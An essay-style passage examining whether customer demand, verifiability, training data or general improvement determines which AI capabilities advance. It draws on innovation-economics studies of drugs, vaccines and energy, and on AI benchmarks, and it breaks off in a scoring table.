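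Developers can learn from the rejection. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, records which suggestions programmers accept and uses that data to retrain the model that makes them. In September 2025 it described a new version that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Developers of larger models can't always learn so directly, because business contracts often forbid training on a customer's code. They can still find out from complaints, surveys and their own tests that agents tend to fix the page but not the server.

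The developer then buys practice material for that weakness. This can be **expert data**, such as a solution written by an experienced programmer or a professional's marks on several of the model's attempts, or a **reinforcement learning environment**, which is a practice task with automatic scoring. For the double charge, a contractor might build a small imitation ticket shop with the fault in it and write a hidden test that sends the same payment request twice and checks that the customer pays only once.

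During training the model attempts the task many times. In one common method, which DeepSeek published in 2024, the computer compares each attempt with the average for the same task:

*adjustment = score of the attempt − average score*

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the hidden test and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25. The two successful attempts get an adjustment of +0.75, so training changes the weights to make their steps more likely. The others get −0.25, which makes their steps less likely. If all eight had failed or all had passed, every adjustment would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that their models pass only some of the time, and they have to keep buying new ones as the models improve.

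Finally, the developer tests the model on tasks of the same type that it was not trained on. Some of these tests are public, and customers and investors watch them. PitchBook (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. PitchBook also put Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools in large companies at 54%.

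Customers respond quickly to a better model. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some of that revenue comes from existing customers moving to the newest Claude, but Sacra also describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them after each release.

The process favours fixing failures that customers notice and that can be scored. It is much easier to write a hidden test that checks whether the airline charges twice than one that checks whether another programmer will understand the code in five years.

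### The price of expertise

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the next year. It also reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on expert data and environments in 2025 and $8 billion a year by 2030. Neither company has published what it actually spent. If Anthropic spent $1 billion in the year to September 2026, that was only about 3% of its revenue. But the choice of practice tasks also determines what the model learns from a much larger computing budget.

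Epoch AI, a research group, found in January 2026 that tasks often cost $200 to $2,000 each. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million.

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing recruit the people who write and mark this material. In October 2025 Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, equivalent to 2,200 full-time workers. The contractors included doctors, lawyers, bankers and management consultants as well as programmers. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for the task.

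OpenAI's GDPval, a test published in 2025, shows how market size can influence the choice of tasks. From each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, OpenAI picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations, which include software developers, lawyers, nurses and estate agents, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work.

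Wages indicate what employers might one day pay for AI, not what they pay now. In 2025, hospitals spent far less on language models than on nurses' wages. GDPval is therefore evidence that OpenAI chose what to measure partly by expected demand, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI trained its models for each occupation.

### Coding for customers or for the laboratory

AI companies also have a reason to train models to code because their own researchers write a lot of code, apart from any demand from outside customers. Claude Code began as an internal tool at Anthropic before the company released it in February 2025.

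Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Quantity is a poor measure of useful work, but Claude's role in Anthropic's model research and development has also grown. Claude was leading 26% of that work by August 2026, up from zero in February, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Leading meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

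Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. On this reading, Anthropic sells coding tools partly to fund work it would want to do even if nobody bought the tools.

Anthropic still needs those sales to help pay for computing power and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more of either if each one-point gain on a common scale of AI ability made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the recent effect is 9%, though it has been rising. Until it reaches 15%, faster progress depends on adding computing power and researchers.

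The influence of revenue is hard to separate from that of internal use when both favour the same skill. If a model gets better at finding faults in large programs, Anthropic can charge for the improvement and immediately use it in its own research. Coding is also easy to score automatically, which would help models improve at it regardless of who was paying.

The two motives are easier to tell apart where they favour different work. Banks want agents that can maintain programs written in the 1970s, but that skill hardly helps anyone train a language model. A laboratory wants agents that can speed up calculations on thousands of chips, a skill few banks need. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities that help with AI research from broad ones that are useful across the economy.

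Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released in January 2026, is better evidence of customers' influence than Claude Code. It opens files, moves between applications and carries out business tasks for people who don't program. An agent that can prepare a sales report may save Anthropic's own staff some time, but that alone would hardly justify the cost of training it. According to Rijo, Anthropic reported that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage.

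## What economics knows about market size and the direction of invention

Coding agents improved while their sales grew, which demand pull predicts, but sales would also have grown if the agents had improved for purely technical reasons, because programmers pay for tools that work. AI companies' revenue figures can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations. Economists have faced the same problem since the 1960s with factory machines, drugs, vaccines and energy, and they have found some ways around it.

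### Patents and investment

Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He sorted patents by the industry that would use the invention, so a new loom counted under textiles even if an engineering firm had invented it. According to Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982), Schmookler found that differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the differences in the number of equipment patents across up to 23 American industries between 1936 and 1950. An industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many of these patents.

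When Schmookler sorted patents by the industry that had produced them, sales accounted for only about 43% of the differences in patent counts. He argued that firms in fields such as chemicals and electronics invented more per dollar of sales because they could draw on more scientific knowledge, but that they aimed their inventions at whichever industries were buying.

Schmookler's equipment patents made up only 6% to 8% of American patents and over-represented older industries such as clothing and timber, so Scherer repeated the test with 245 manufacturing industries. Four students read 15,112 patents issued to 443 large companies in 1976 and 1977 and worked out who would use each invention. Investment now accounted for 54% of the differences in equipment patents. For patents on materials, the best measures of demand accounted for only 15% to 20%.

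Neither study shows whether investment led to invention or the reverse. A mill owner may buy looms because somebody has invented a better one. Timing didn't settle the question either, because Scherer found that patents matched investment in roughly the year of the invention more closely than they matched investment in the two years before it.

### Ageing and new drugs

Separating the effects of demand from those of supply requires a cause that changes the size of a market without changing the science. If sales of heart drugs and the number of new heart drugs both double, either could have caused the other. But if sales grow because there are more 60-year-olds, new drugs did not cause the growth.

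Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers in this way. For each type of drug, they calculated:

*potential market = sum over age groups of (group's total income × share of income it spends on the drug)*

They took the spending shares from household surveys in the late 1990s and kept them fixed, so a popular new drug could not raise the measure by itself. In an invented example, the young and the middle-aged each earn $1,000 billion in total. The young spend 0.1% of their income on blood pressure drugs and the middle-aged spend 0.3%, so the market is $4 billion. If the total income of the young falls to $900 billion and that of the middle-aged rises to $1,200 billion, the potential market grows to $4.5 billion. The potential market for an acne drug with the opposite spending pattern shrinks from $4 billion to $3.9 billion.

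Acemoglu and Linn compared 33 types of drug across five-year periods from 1970 to 2000. When the potential market for one type grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by about 4%, with a margin of error from roughly 1.6% to 6.1%. The number of drugs with a completely new active ingredient rose by about 3.5%, and seemed to respond even more to the market's size five years later, which companies can predict from the ageing of the population.

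In doctors' records, actual use of a drug type also rose by about 4% for every 1% of growth in its potential market. New drugs therefore increased roughly in proportion to actual use, which makes the 4% effect more plausible than it seems. But the new drugs may have caused some of the extra use, so part of the original problem remains.

The main estimate is also fragile. It fell to 1.8% when Acemoglu and Linn gave every drug type equal weight, and to 1.7% when they left out antibiotics; neither figure is distinguishable from zero. A later study, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a weaker response. It estimated that one more new drug requires $1.8 billion in extra revenue, which implies that a 10% larger market yields less than 5% more new drugs.

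The 4% figure describes how research shifted between types of drug, not how much total research changed. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for changes that affected all drugs at once, a 1% larger market was associated with only about 0.2% more new drugs. This comparison is rough because other things changed over those 30 years, but it suggests that market size does more to redirect research than to increase it.

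### Vaccines

Governments can change a market much faster than ageing does. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004) studied three American policies meant to raise vaccination rates. A fund set up in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Each policy made some vaccines more profitable, and Finkelstein found no earlier surge of research that might have prompted the policy.

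Finkelstein compared the six affected vaccines with vaccines for 26 diseases that the policies did not touch. Before the policies, companies had been starting about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected vaccine. The policies added about 1.2 a year. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected annual sales by an average of $308 million, and a trial represented about $16.2 million of spending, so:

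*extra research per dollar of annual sales = (1.2 × $16.2 million) / $308 million ≈ 6 cents*

The response came in the late stages of development. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, but the data on both were so poor that she could have missed one. More than half of the extra clinical trials were for products that combined separate vaccines. Approvals rose after seven years or more, but Finkelstein estimated that for most of the diseases the new products only took sales from existing ones.

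If AI works the same way, new customers will first lead to more products built with known techniques, and may do little for the basic research that produces advances like the transformer.

### Energy prices

Oil prices jumped in 1973 because of a war and an embargo, not because of anything inventors had done. American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975.

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) measured this response with patents from 1970 to 1994. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), which summarises the results for 11 technologies, reports that a lasting 10% rise in energy prices increased patenting by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. Popp measured each field's share of all American patents, so the estimate also reflects the direction of research.

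Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s. Popp suspected that inventors had used up the easier ideas, and checked this by counting how often later patents cited earlier ones. New energy patents became less likely to be cited over time, which suggests that they gave later inventors less to build on. Both prices and the quality of existing knowledge affected patenting. When Popp replaced the citation measure with a time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce patenting. Studies of demand that ignore what is technically possible can therefore get the direction of its effect wrong.

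In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1998), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied products such as air conditioners. They linked a quarter to a half of the improvement in energy efficiency to rising energy prices, and found that a sizeable part had nothing to do with prices or regulation. Efficiency responded more strongly to prices once manufacturers had to put energy labels on their products, which let buyers see and reward improvements.

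Inventors also tend to improve only what their customers need. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution. After a new law let power companies trade pollution permits, the number of scrubber patents fell, but scrubbers began to remove more sulphur dioxide.

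### Need, demand and feasibility

By the late 1970s, many writers on innovation policy took it as proven that demand governs invention. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the research behind this belief and judged many of the studies' conclusions invalid.

Mowery and Rosenberg objected mainly to how many of these studies defined demand. Economists use the word to mean how much people would buy at each price, but these studies counted almost any need that an inventor had noticed. Every successful product meets some need, so under that definition demand explains every success and no evidence can count against it. They also criticised studies that chose their cases by outcome. A researcher who interviews only the makers of successful products will not hear about the needs that nobody managed to meet.

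Need does not make an invention feasible. In 1990 a cure for Alzheimer's disease would have had millions of buyers, but nobody knew how to make one. Need also does not always amount to demand. Acemoglu and Linn, citing earlier work, note that companies do too little research on malaria because most people who have it can't pay much.

Mowery and Rosenberg agreed that innovation needs demand but denied that demand is enough. The later studies of drugs, vaccines and energy avoid their first objection, because they measure demand in money and include fields with little innovation, but they don't remove the problem of feasibility. Acemoglu and Linn's method cancels out any permanent difference in difficulty between types of drug, so it can show what happens when the market for one type grows, but not why some diseases remain so much harder to treat than others.

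### A rule for choosing projects

A simple rule combines demand and feasibility. A firm works on capability *i* when:

*expected revenue from i × added chance of success > cost of the work*

Revenue here means what the firm keeps over the life of the product after paying the cost of serving customers. The added chance is how much the project raises the chance of success. For example, a project that raises it from 20% to 80% adds 60 percentage points. The figures below are invented.

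| | Laundry robot | Agent that checks customs forms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | $50 billion | $400 million |
| Chance of success without the project | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of success with the project | 2% | 80% |
| Expected gain | $500 million | $240 million |
| Cost | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Does the firm go ahead? | No | Yes |

The firm chooses the customs agent, although the market for the robot is 125 times larger. It might decide to build the robot if expected revenue rose to $120 billion, making the project worth $1.2 billion, or if a better training method raised the chance of success to 4%, making it worth $1.5 billion with no change in demand. In both cases, many outsiders would conclude that the firm started work on the robot because its market was enormous.

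The theoretical model behind Acemoglu and Linn's study has a similar structure:

*new drugs per year = research productivity × annual profit − interest rate*

If the result is negative, companies do no research on that type of drug. Suppose finding a new drug takes $100 million of research on average, the best drug of its type earns $30 million a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The formula gives 30/100 − 0.05 = 0.25 new drugs a year, or one every four years. Doubling the profit or halving the cost of finding a drug would raise this to 0.55 a year, so we couldn't tell from the number of new drugs alone which of the two had changed.

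### One model, many markets

A drug usually treats one condition, but the same AI model can check customs forms, write software and summarise medical notes. If programmers have already paid for a model that reads long documents well, an AI agent that checks customs forms might cost $5 million to develop instead of $50 million. A small market can then get a product that it could not have paid for alone.

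Bresnahan and Trajtenberg analysed general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995). A **general-purpose technology**, such as the steam engine or the computer, is used in many industries, has a lot of room for improvement, and makes research in those industries more productive. A better language model, for example, gives a legal software company more reason to invest in its own product. If that product sells, the company buys more from the model's developer, which can then afford to build a better model that also helps hospitals. Gamers helped AI researchers in a similar way by paying for Nvidia's chip designs.

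This arrangement can also lead to what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "too little, too late" innovation. Suppose an improvement would cost a developer $100 million and be worth $40 million to each of five industries, or $200 million in all. No industry would pay for it alone. If competition and ordinary pricing limited the developer to 40% of the benefit, it would collect only $80 million and so would not make the improvement.

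Even a good technology can take a long time to bring benefits. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models an early period in which productivity grows slowly or even falls while businesses build the equipment and skills they need. Low AI sales to an industry today are therefore weak evidence that AI will never be useful there.

### The hardware lottery

The chance of success in the decision rule depends partly on the available machines. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can look like a failure for years if nobody has a machine that runs it well. Neural networks are a plausible example, since they took off once researchers could train them on graphics cards made for gaming.

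Hooker expected progress to become more uneven as chips became more specialised, because trying ideas that didn't suit them would cost more. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to language models. Commonly used transformers write one token at a time, whereas a text diffusion model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and improves many words at once over several rounds. Chips built around the usual method could hold back text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. But many text diffusion models are themselves transformers and run on the same chips, which makes the example less clear-cut.

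Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write programs for promising types of chip before those chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a market to build for. Google designed its TPU for neural networks it already wanted to run, so in that case the chip followed the research. But the design also gave Google a reason to stay with similar networks.

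### What each idea predicts for AI

AI progress can be described fairly well without mentioning customers. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled it with only two inputs:

*AI output = productivity × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8*

Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten. That growth would double output (32^0.2 = 2) if the number of researchers stayed the same. With both inputs included, the model accounted for 73% of the variation in an index of AI test results and 88% of the variation in the number of papers. Customers could still matter, because their money may have bought the computers and paid the researchers. The model describes how much progress there was, but not which abilities improved.

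Predictions about direction are more useful for telling the theories apart.

| Idea | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand pull | When customers' spending on a task rises for a non-technical reason, AI improves faster at that task than at similar ones | AI improves no faster at the task, or had already sped up before the money arrived |
| Technology push | AI improves first at tasks that suit current training methods, even if few people pay for them | Among tasks that suit training equally well, progress closely follows spending |
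| General-purpose technology | Spending in one industry improves models for others | Improvements stay within the tasks that customers paid for |
| Hardware lottery | Methods that suit existing chips get most of the research and pull ahead | Rival methods still do worse on chips and software designed for them |

A test of demand pull needs a change in demand that has an outside cause, as in the drug and vaccine studies. For example, a government might start paying hospitals to use AI for medical notes, much as Medicare began to pay for flu vaccines. A researcher could then compare AI's progress on medical notes with its progress on legal notes, which got no new money. But if AI is a general-purpose technology, the hospitals' spending would probably lead to better legal notes too. The gap would then be small, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that demand had made little difference.

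## Does demand predict which capabilities advance next?

Economists lack a clean test of demand pull in AI, but they can pick a past date, list the tasks on which people were spending or expected to spend the most, and see what AI became able to do over the next few years. This shows how well a forecaster who looked only at markets would have done, though it can't explain why any capability advanced.

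### Starting in 2012

Customers were already paying for speech recognition in 2012. Nuance, the best-known specialist, had revenue of $1.65 billion that year, and Apple had put Siri on the iPhone the previous autumn. Translation was a bigger business. The research firm Common Sense Advisory put the market for language services at $33.5 billion, most of it for human translators.

Speech recognition and machine translation both advanced quickly. On a standard test of recorded phone calls, a Microsoft system got 18.5% of the words wrong in 2011, and another got 5.1% wrong in 2017. When Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, it reported 60% fewer errors on a set of simple sentences.

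The capabilities with the largest expected markets advanced more slowly. In May 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that by 2025 automating office and professional work might be worth $5.2–6.7 trillion a year, advanced robots $1.7–4.5 trillion and self-driving vehicles $0.2–1.9 trillion. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had just begun testing cars with nobody at the wheel in a suburb of Phoenix. iRobot, the best-known maker of household robots, was still selling mainly vacuum cleaners.

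Hardly anyone would have paid for a program that played Go. In 2012, a leading program needed a four-stone head start to beat a top professional. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, four games to one.

### Starting in 2018

By 2018 the Brookings Institution had counted about $80 billion of investment in self-driving cars over roughly three years. General Motors planned a large robot taxi service for 2019, and Morgan Stanley valued Waymo at $175 billion. McKinsey expected AI to create the most value in marketing and sales, at $1.4–2.6 trillion a year.

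Demand correctly predicted progress in marketing, where the systems that rank ads and posts kept improving. Progress in driving was much slower. General Motors postponed its service, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023, and stopped funding robot taxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo succeeded, but late and in only a few cities. By April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Household robots did worse than driving. The companies behind Jibo and Kuri, two social home robots, gave up on them in 2018, and the Japanese maker of a laundry-folding machine went bankrupt in 2019.

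Two of the biggest advances had little revenue behind them. The first was protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's 2020 competition. Drug companies had an obvious use for such predictions, but DeepMind was not selling any. The second was open-ended writing. OpenAI was a non-profit when it released its first GPT model in June 2018, and the model had no customers. The mass market for such models came four and a half years later, with ChatGPT.

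### Starting in 2023

In June 2023 McKinsey estimated that about three-quarters of generative AI's potential value lay in customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. That October, researchers published SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in public software projects. The best model tested, Claude 2, fixed 2% of them. Two years later Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 80.9% of a smaller set that engineers had checked for fairness. Even allowing for the change of test, coding is the clearest case of demand predicting which capability would advance.

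AI customer service also advanced, with setbacks. The payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people, but it resumed hiring customer service agents in 2025 because quality had declined.

AI advanced at least as fast in mathematics as in coding, although mathematics had almost no paying customers. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions the generalized form of this result alongside AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations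 of fluid flow. Famous proofs may bring an AI company publicity and investors, even though few customers buy proofs.

Progress on home robots remained slow. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators take over remotely for chores the robot had not learned.

### Counting hits and misses

| Starting date | Large market, clear progress | Large market, slow progress | Little revenue, clear progress |
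|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Speech recognition, translation | Self-driving cars, household robots, automated office work | Go |
| 2018 | Ad and feed ranking | Self-driving cars, household robots | Protein structure, open-ended writing |
| 2023 | Coding, customer service | Household robots | Mathematics |

Five of the 11 entries with large markets made clear progress within about five years, or five of eight if each capability counts only once. There is no similar success rate for tasks with little revenue, because nobody keeps a list of the thousands of tasks that had no market and made no progress. So the last column shows only that AI can advance a long way without customers.

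Office work counts as a miss from 2012, but AI now does a good deal of it, so McKinsey picked the right market ten years too early. A list of large markets seems to be a better guide to what people will use AI for once it works than to when it will work.

Existing sales were a better guide than forecasts to which capabilities would advance next. People were already buying dictation software in 2012, targeted ads in 2018 and coding assistants in 2023, whereas the money behind self-driving cars came from investors. But sales also reflect what already works, so a forecaster who relies on them is using evidence of current capability as well as demand.

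### How cheaply a machine can check the work

**Verifiability** is how cheaply and reliably a machine can check whether an answer or piece of work is right. It matters because reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. Scoring a million attempts costs $1,000 if a computer can test each for a tenth of a cent, but about $21 million if a professional paid $85 an hour spends 15 minutes on each.

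A check that takes little effort to run also has to be accurate. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the check accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones pass. Training then rewards all 595, and about five out of six of them are wrong.

Results in Go, protein structure prediction and mathematics can all be checked reliably. The rules of Go determine who won, so a later version of AlphaGo could learn from 4.9 million games against itself. Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in a laboratory. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release.

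Driving is much harder to check. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Simulators can speed this up, but someone then has to check that they match real driving conditions.

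Reliability also affects demand. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) points out that a system might beat people in almost every case and still be commercially undesirable because it fails catastrophically in the rest. A product that fails once in a thousand uses can still sell if the failure is a bad chatbot answer, but not if it is a taxi crash.

Developers can pay to improve verifiability. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, for which 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 marking criteria for medical conversations. Another AI model applies the criteria automatically. If companies build such checks because the market is large, demand has contributed to progress even where verifiability looks like the immediate cause. The checks may still miss things that a doctor would notice.

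### How much training data exists

Brundage also told forecasters to track the availability of training data, which varies a lot between tasks. That variation explains much of the table, because text and code were plentiful online while records of physical work were scarce.

The amount of available data does not explain progress in two of the cases. AlphaGo's later version needed no human games, because a reliable way to check results lets a model generate its own training data. Tesla can collect video from millions of customers' cars, but its self-driving software improved slowly. Video of ordinary driving contains few of the rare events that matter most, such as a child running out from behind a van.

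### Everything improving together

Another possibility is that AI mostly gets better at everything at once, in which case neither markets nor checks matter much for the direction of progress. The **Epoch Capabilities Index** helps to test this. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and tests on a single scale. In a simple version:

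*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))*

Here *s* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and an *s* of 0.1, the expected score is 50% for a model at 140, 73% for one at 150, and 88% for one at 160. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published results, which lets us compare two models that have never taken the same test. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals depend on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, so a ten-point gain at one level may not equal a ten-point gain at another.

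A single score works well only if results on different tests are correlated, and they largely are. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of tests, 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

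Squaring the correlation between two tests gives a rough measure of how much variation they share, which is 62% for tests of the same kind and 46% for tests of different kinds. Anything that improves one kind of work and not the others, including customer spending, can explain at most about 16 percentage points of the variation, which is the difference between those figures. Both figures may be too high, because many of the comparisons include models released years apart, and a much newer model is better than an old one at almost anything.

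Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result by another method. It computed the weighted sums of test scores that account for the most variation. The first, a general measure of ability, accounted for about half. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. That fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, so a company's commercial priorities may have a small but noticeable effect on what its models do well.

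Demand may still explain the shared part, which has two possible causes. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves and raises performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, and developers work on each separately because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, demand would be causing the general improvement. Companies spend heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, which suggests that our world is at least partly contingent.

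Scores on two tasks can also be highly correlated when models do far better on one than the other. If ten models score between 80% and 95% on a coding test and between 1% and 4% on a robotics test, in the same order, the rank correlation is perfect. A robotics company therefore can't use the index to predict whether its product will work next year.

### What has been driving the general rise

Demand might still explain the overall pace if customers' money went into ever larger training runs. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that capabilities had grown in recent years mainly because of better algorithms. Kaplan added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than three times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

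Money still matters because it buys computing power, which Kaplan also called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on having more computing power.

Customers can also influence general progress through the data developers choose. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the balance could differ in leading models.

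Reinforcement learning accounts for another part of the rise. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after the first stage of training, but they scored 127 and 149 on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to this kind of training. Because reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's output, general progress since then may have favoured work that computers can check.

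Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, has sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models, measured on a logarithmic scale, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. But OpenAI took the test text from its own software, so the result may partly reflect how hard the company has worked on code.

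Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) shows what a forecast looks like if only general improvement matters. In the model, investment increases a single quantity, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and AI automates more tasks as that quantity grows. Customers affect how fast this happens, but data shortages don't. The model also leaves out differences such as that between manual and mental work, where the back-test found the biggest gaps.

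### Progress by type of work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model by its **time horizon**. This is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model can complete on half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons across several types of work.

| Type of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Time taken to double |
|---|---|---|
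| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40–100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while Tesla's would double. METR used a different method for driving, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Maths kept pace with software even though maths has a tiny fraction of software's customers.

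The comparison is also biased because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which METR points out makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly feature in these tests. Across a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, METR also found no significant link between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. This is only weak evidence that demand doesn't predict progress, because a higher price may reflect a harder job as well as stronger demand.

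Time horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

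OpenAI chose the occupations in GDPval by their total pay, and human experts judge the work. They rated GPT-5's output at least as good as a professional's in 38.8% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2's in 70.9% four months later, in December 2025. AI therefore improved quickly at valuable work that has no obvious automatic check, which suggests that verifiability doesn't fully explain which capabilities advance. Spending on expert data may have helped, and so may general improvement in the models.

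Demand helped far less on the Remote Labor Index, a test from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. It consists of 240 freelance projects, including animations, product designs and architectural plans. The average project had cost about $630 and taken a person 29 hours. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. That result is more than a year old, but GDPval scores from the same autumn were many times higher. The freelance projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many required the agent to judge pictures, sound or video.

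AI models are still weak at vision. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and similar questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

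Neither demand nor verifiability easily explains that. Factories, shops and robot makers would all pay for reliable vision, and a computer can easily check a count of mugs against the right number. A lack of data may be a better explanation, since people who post a photograph online rarely record how many mugs are in it. The 73% applies only to this exam, however. Kelly's team kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and a different mix of subjects would have given a different share.

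### Scoring five capabilities

The table below scores each capability from 1 to 5 on how much people already spend on having the work done, by humans or machines; how cheaply and reliably a computer can check the work; and how much relevant training data developers can get. The scores are rough judgements.

| Capability | Demand | Verifiability | Data | Verifiability + data | Progress since 2023 |
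|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in software | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Very fast |
| Proving theorems | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Very fast |
| Driving in an unfamiliar city | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Moderate |
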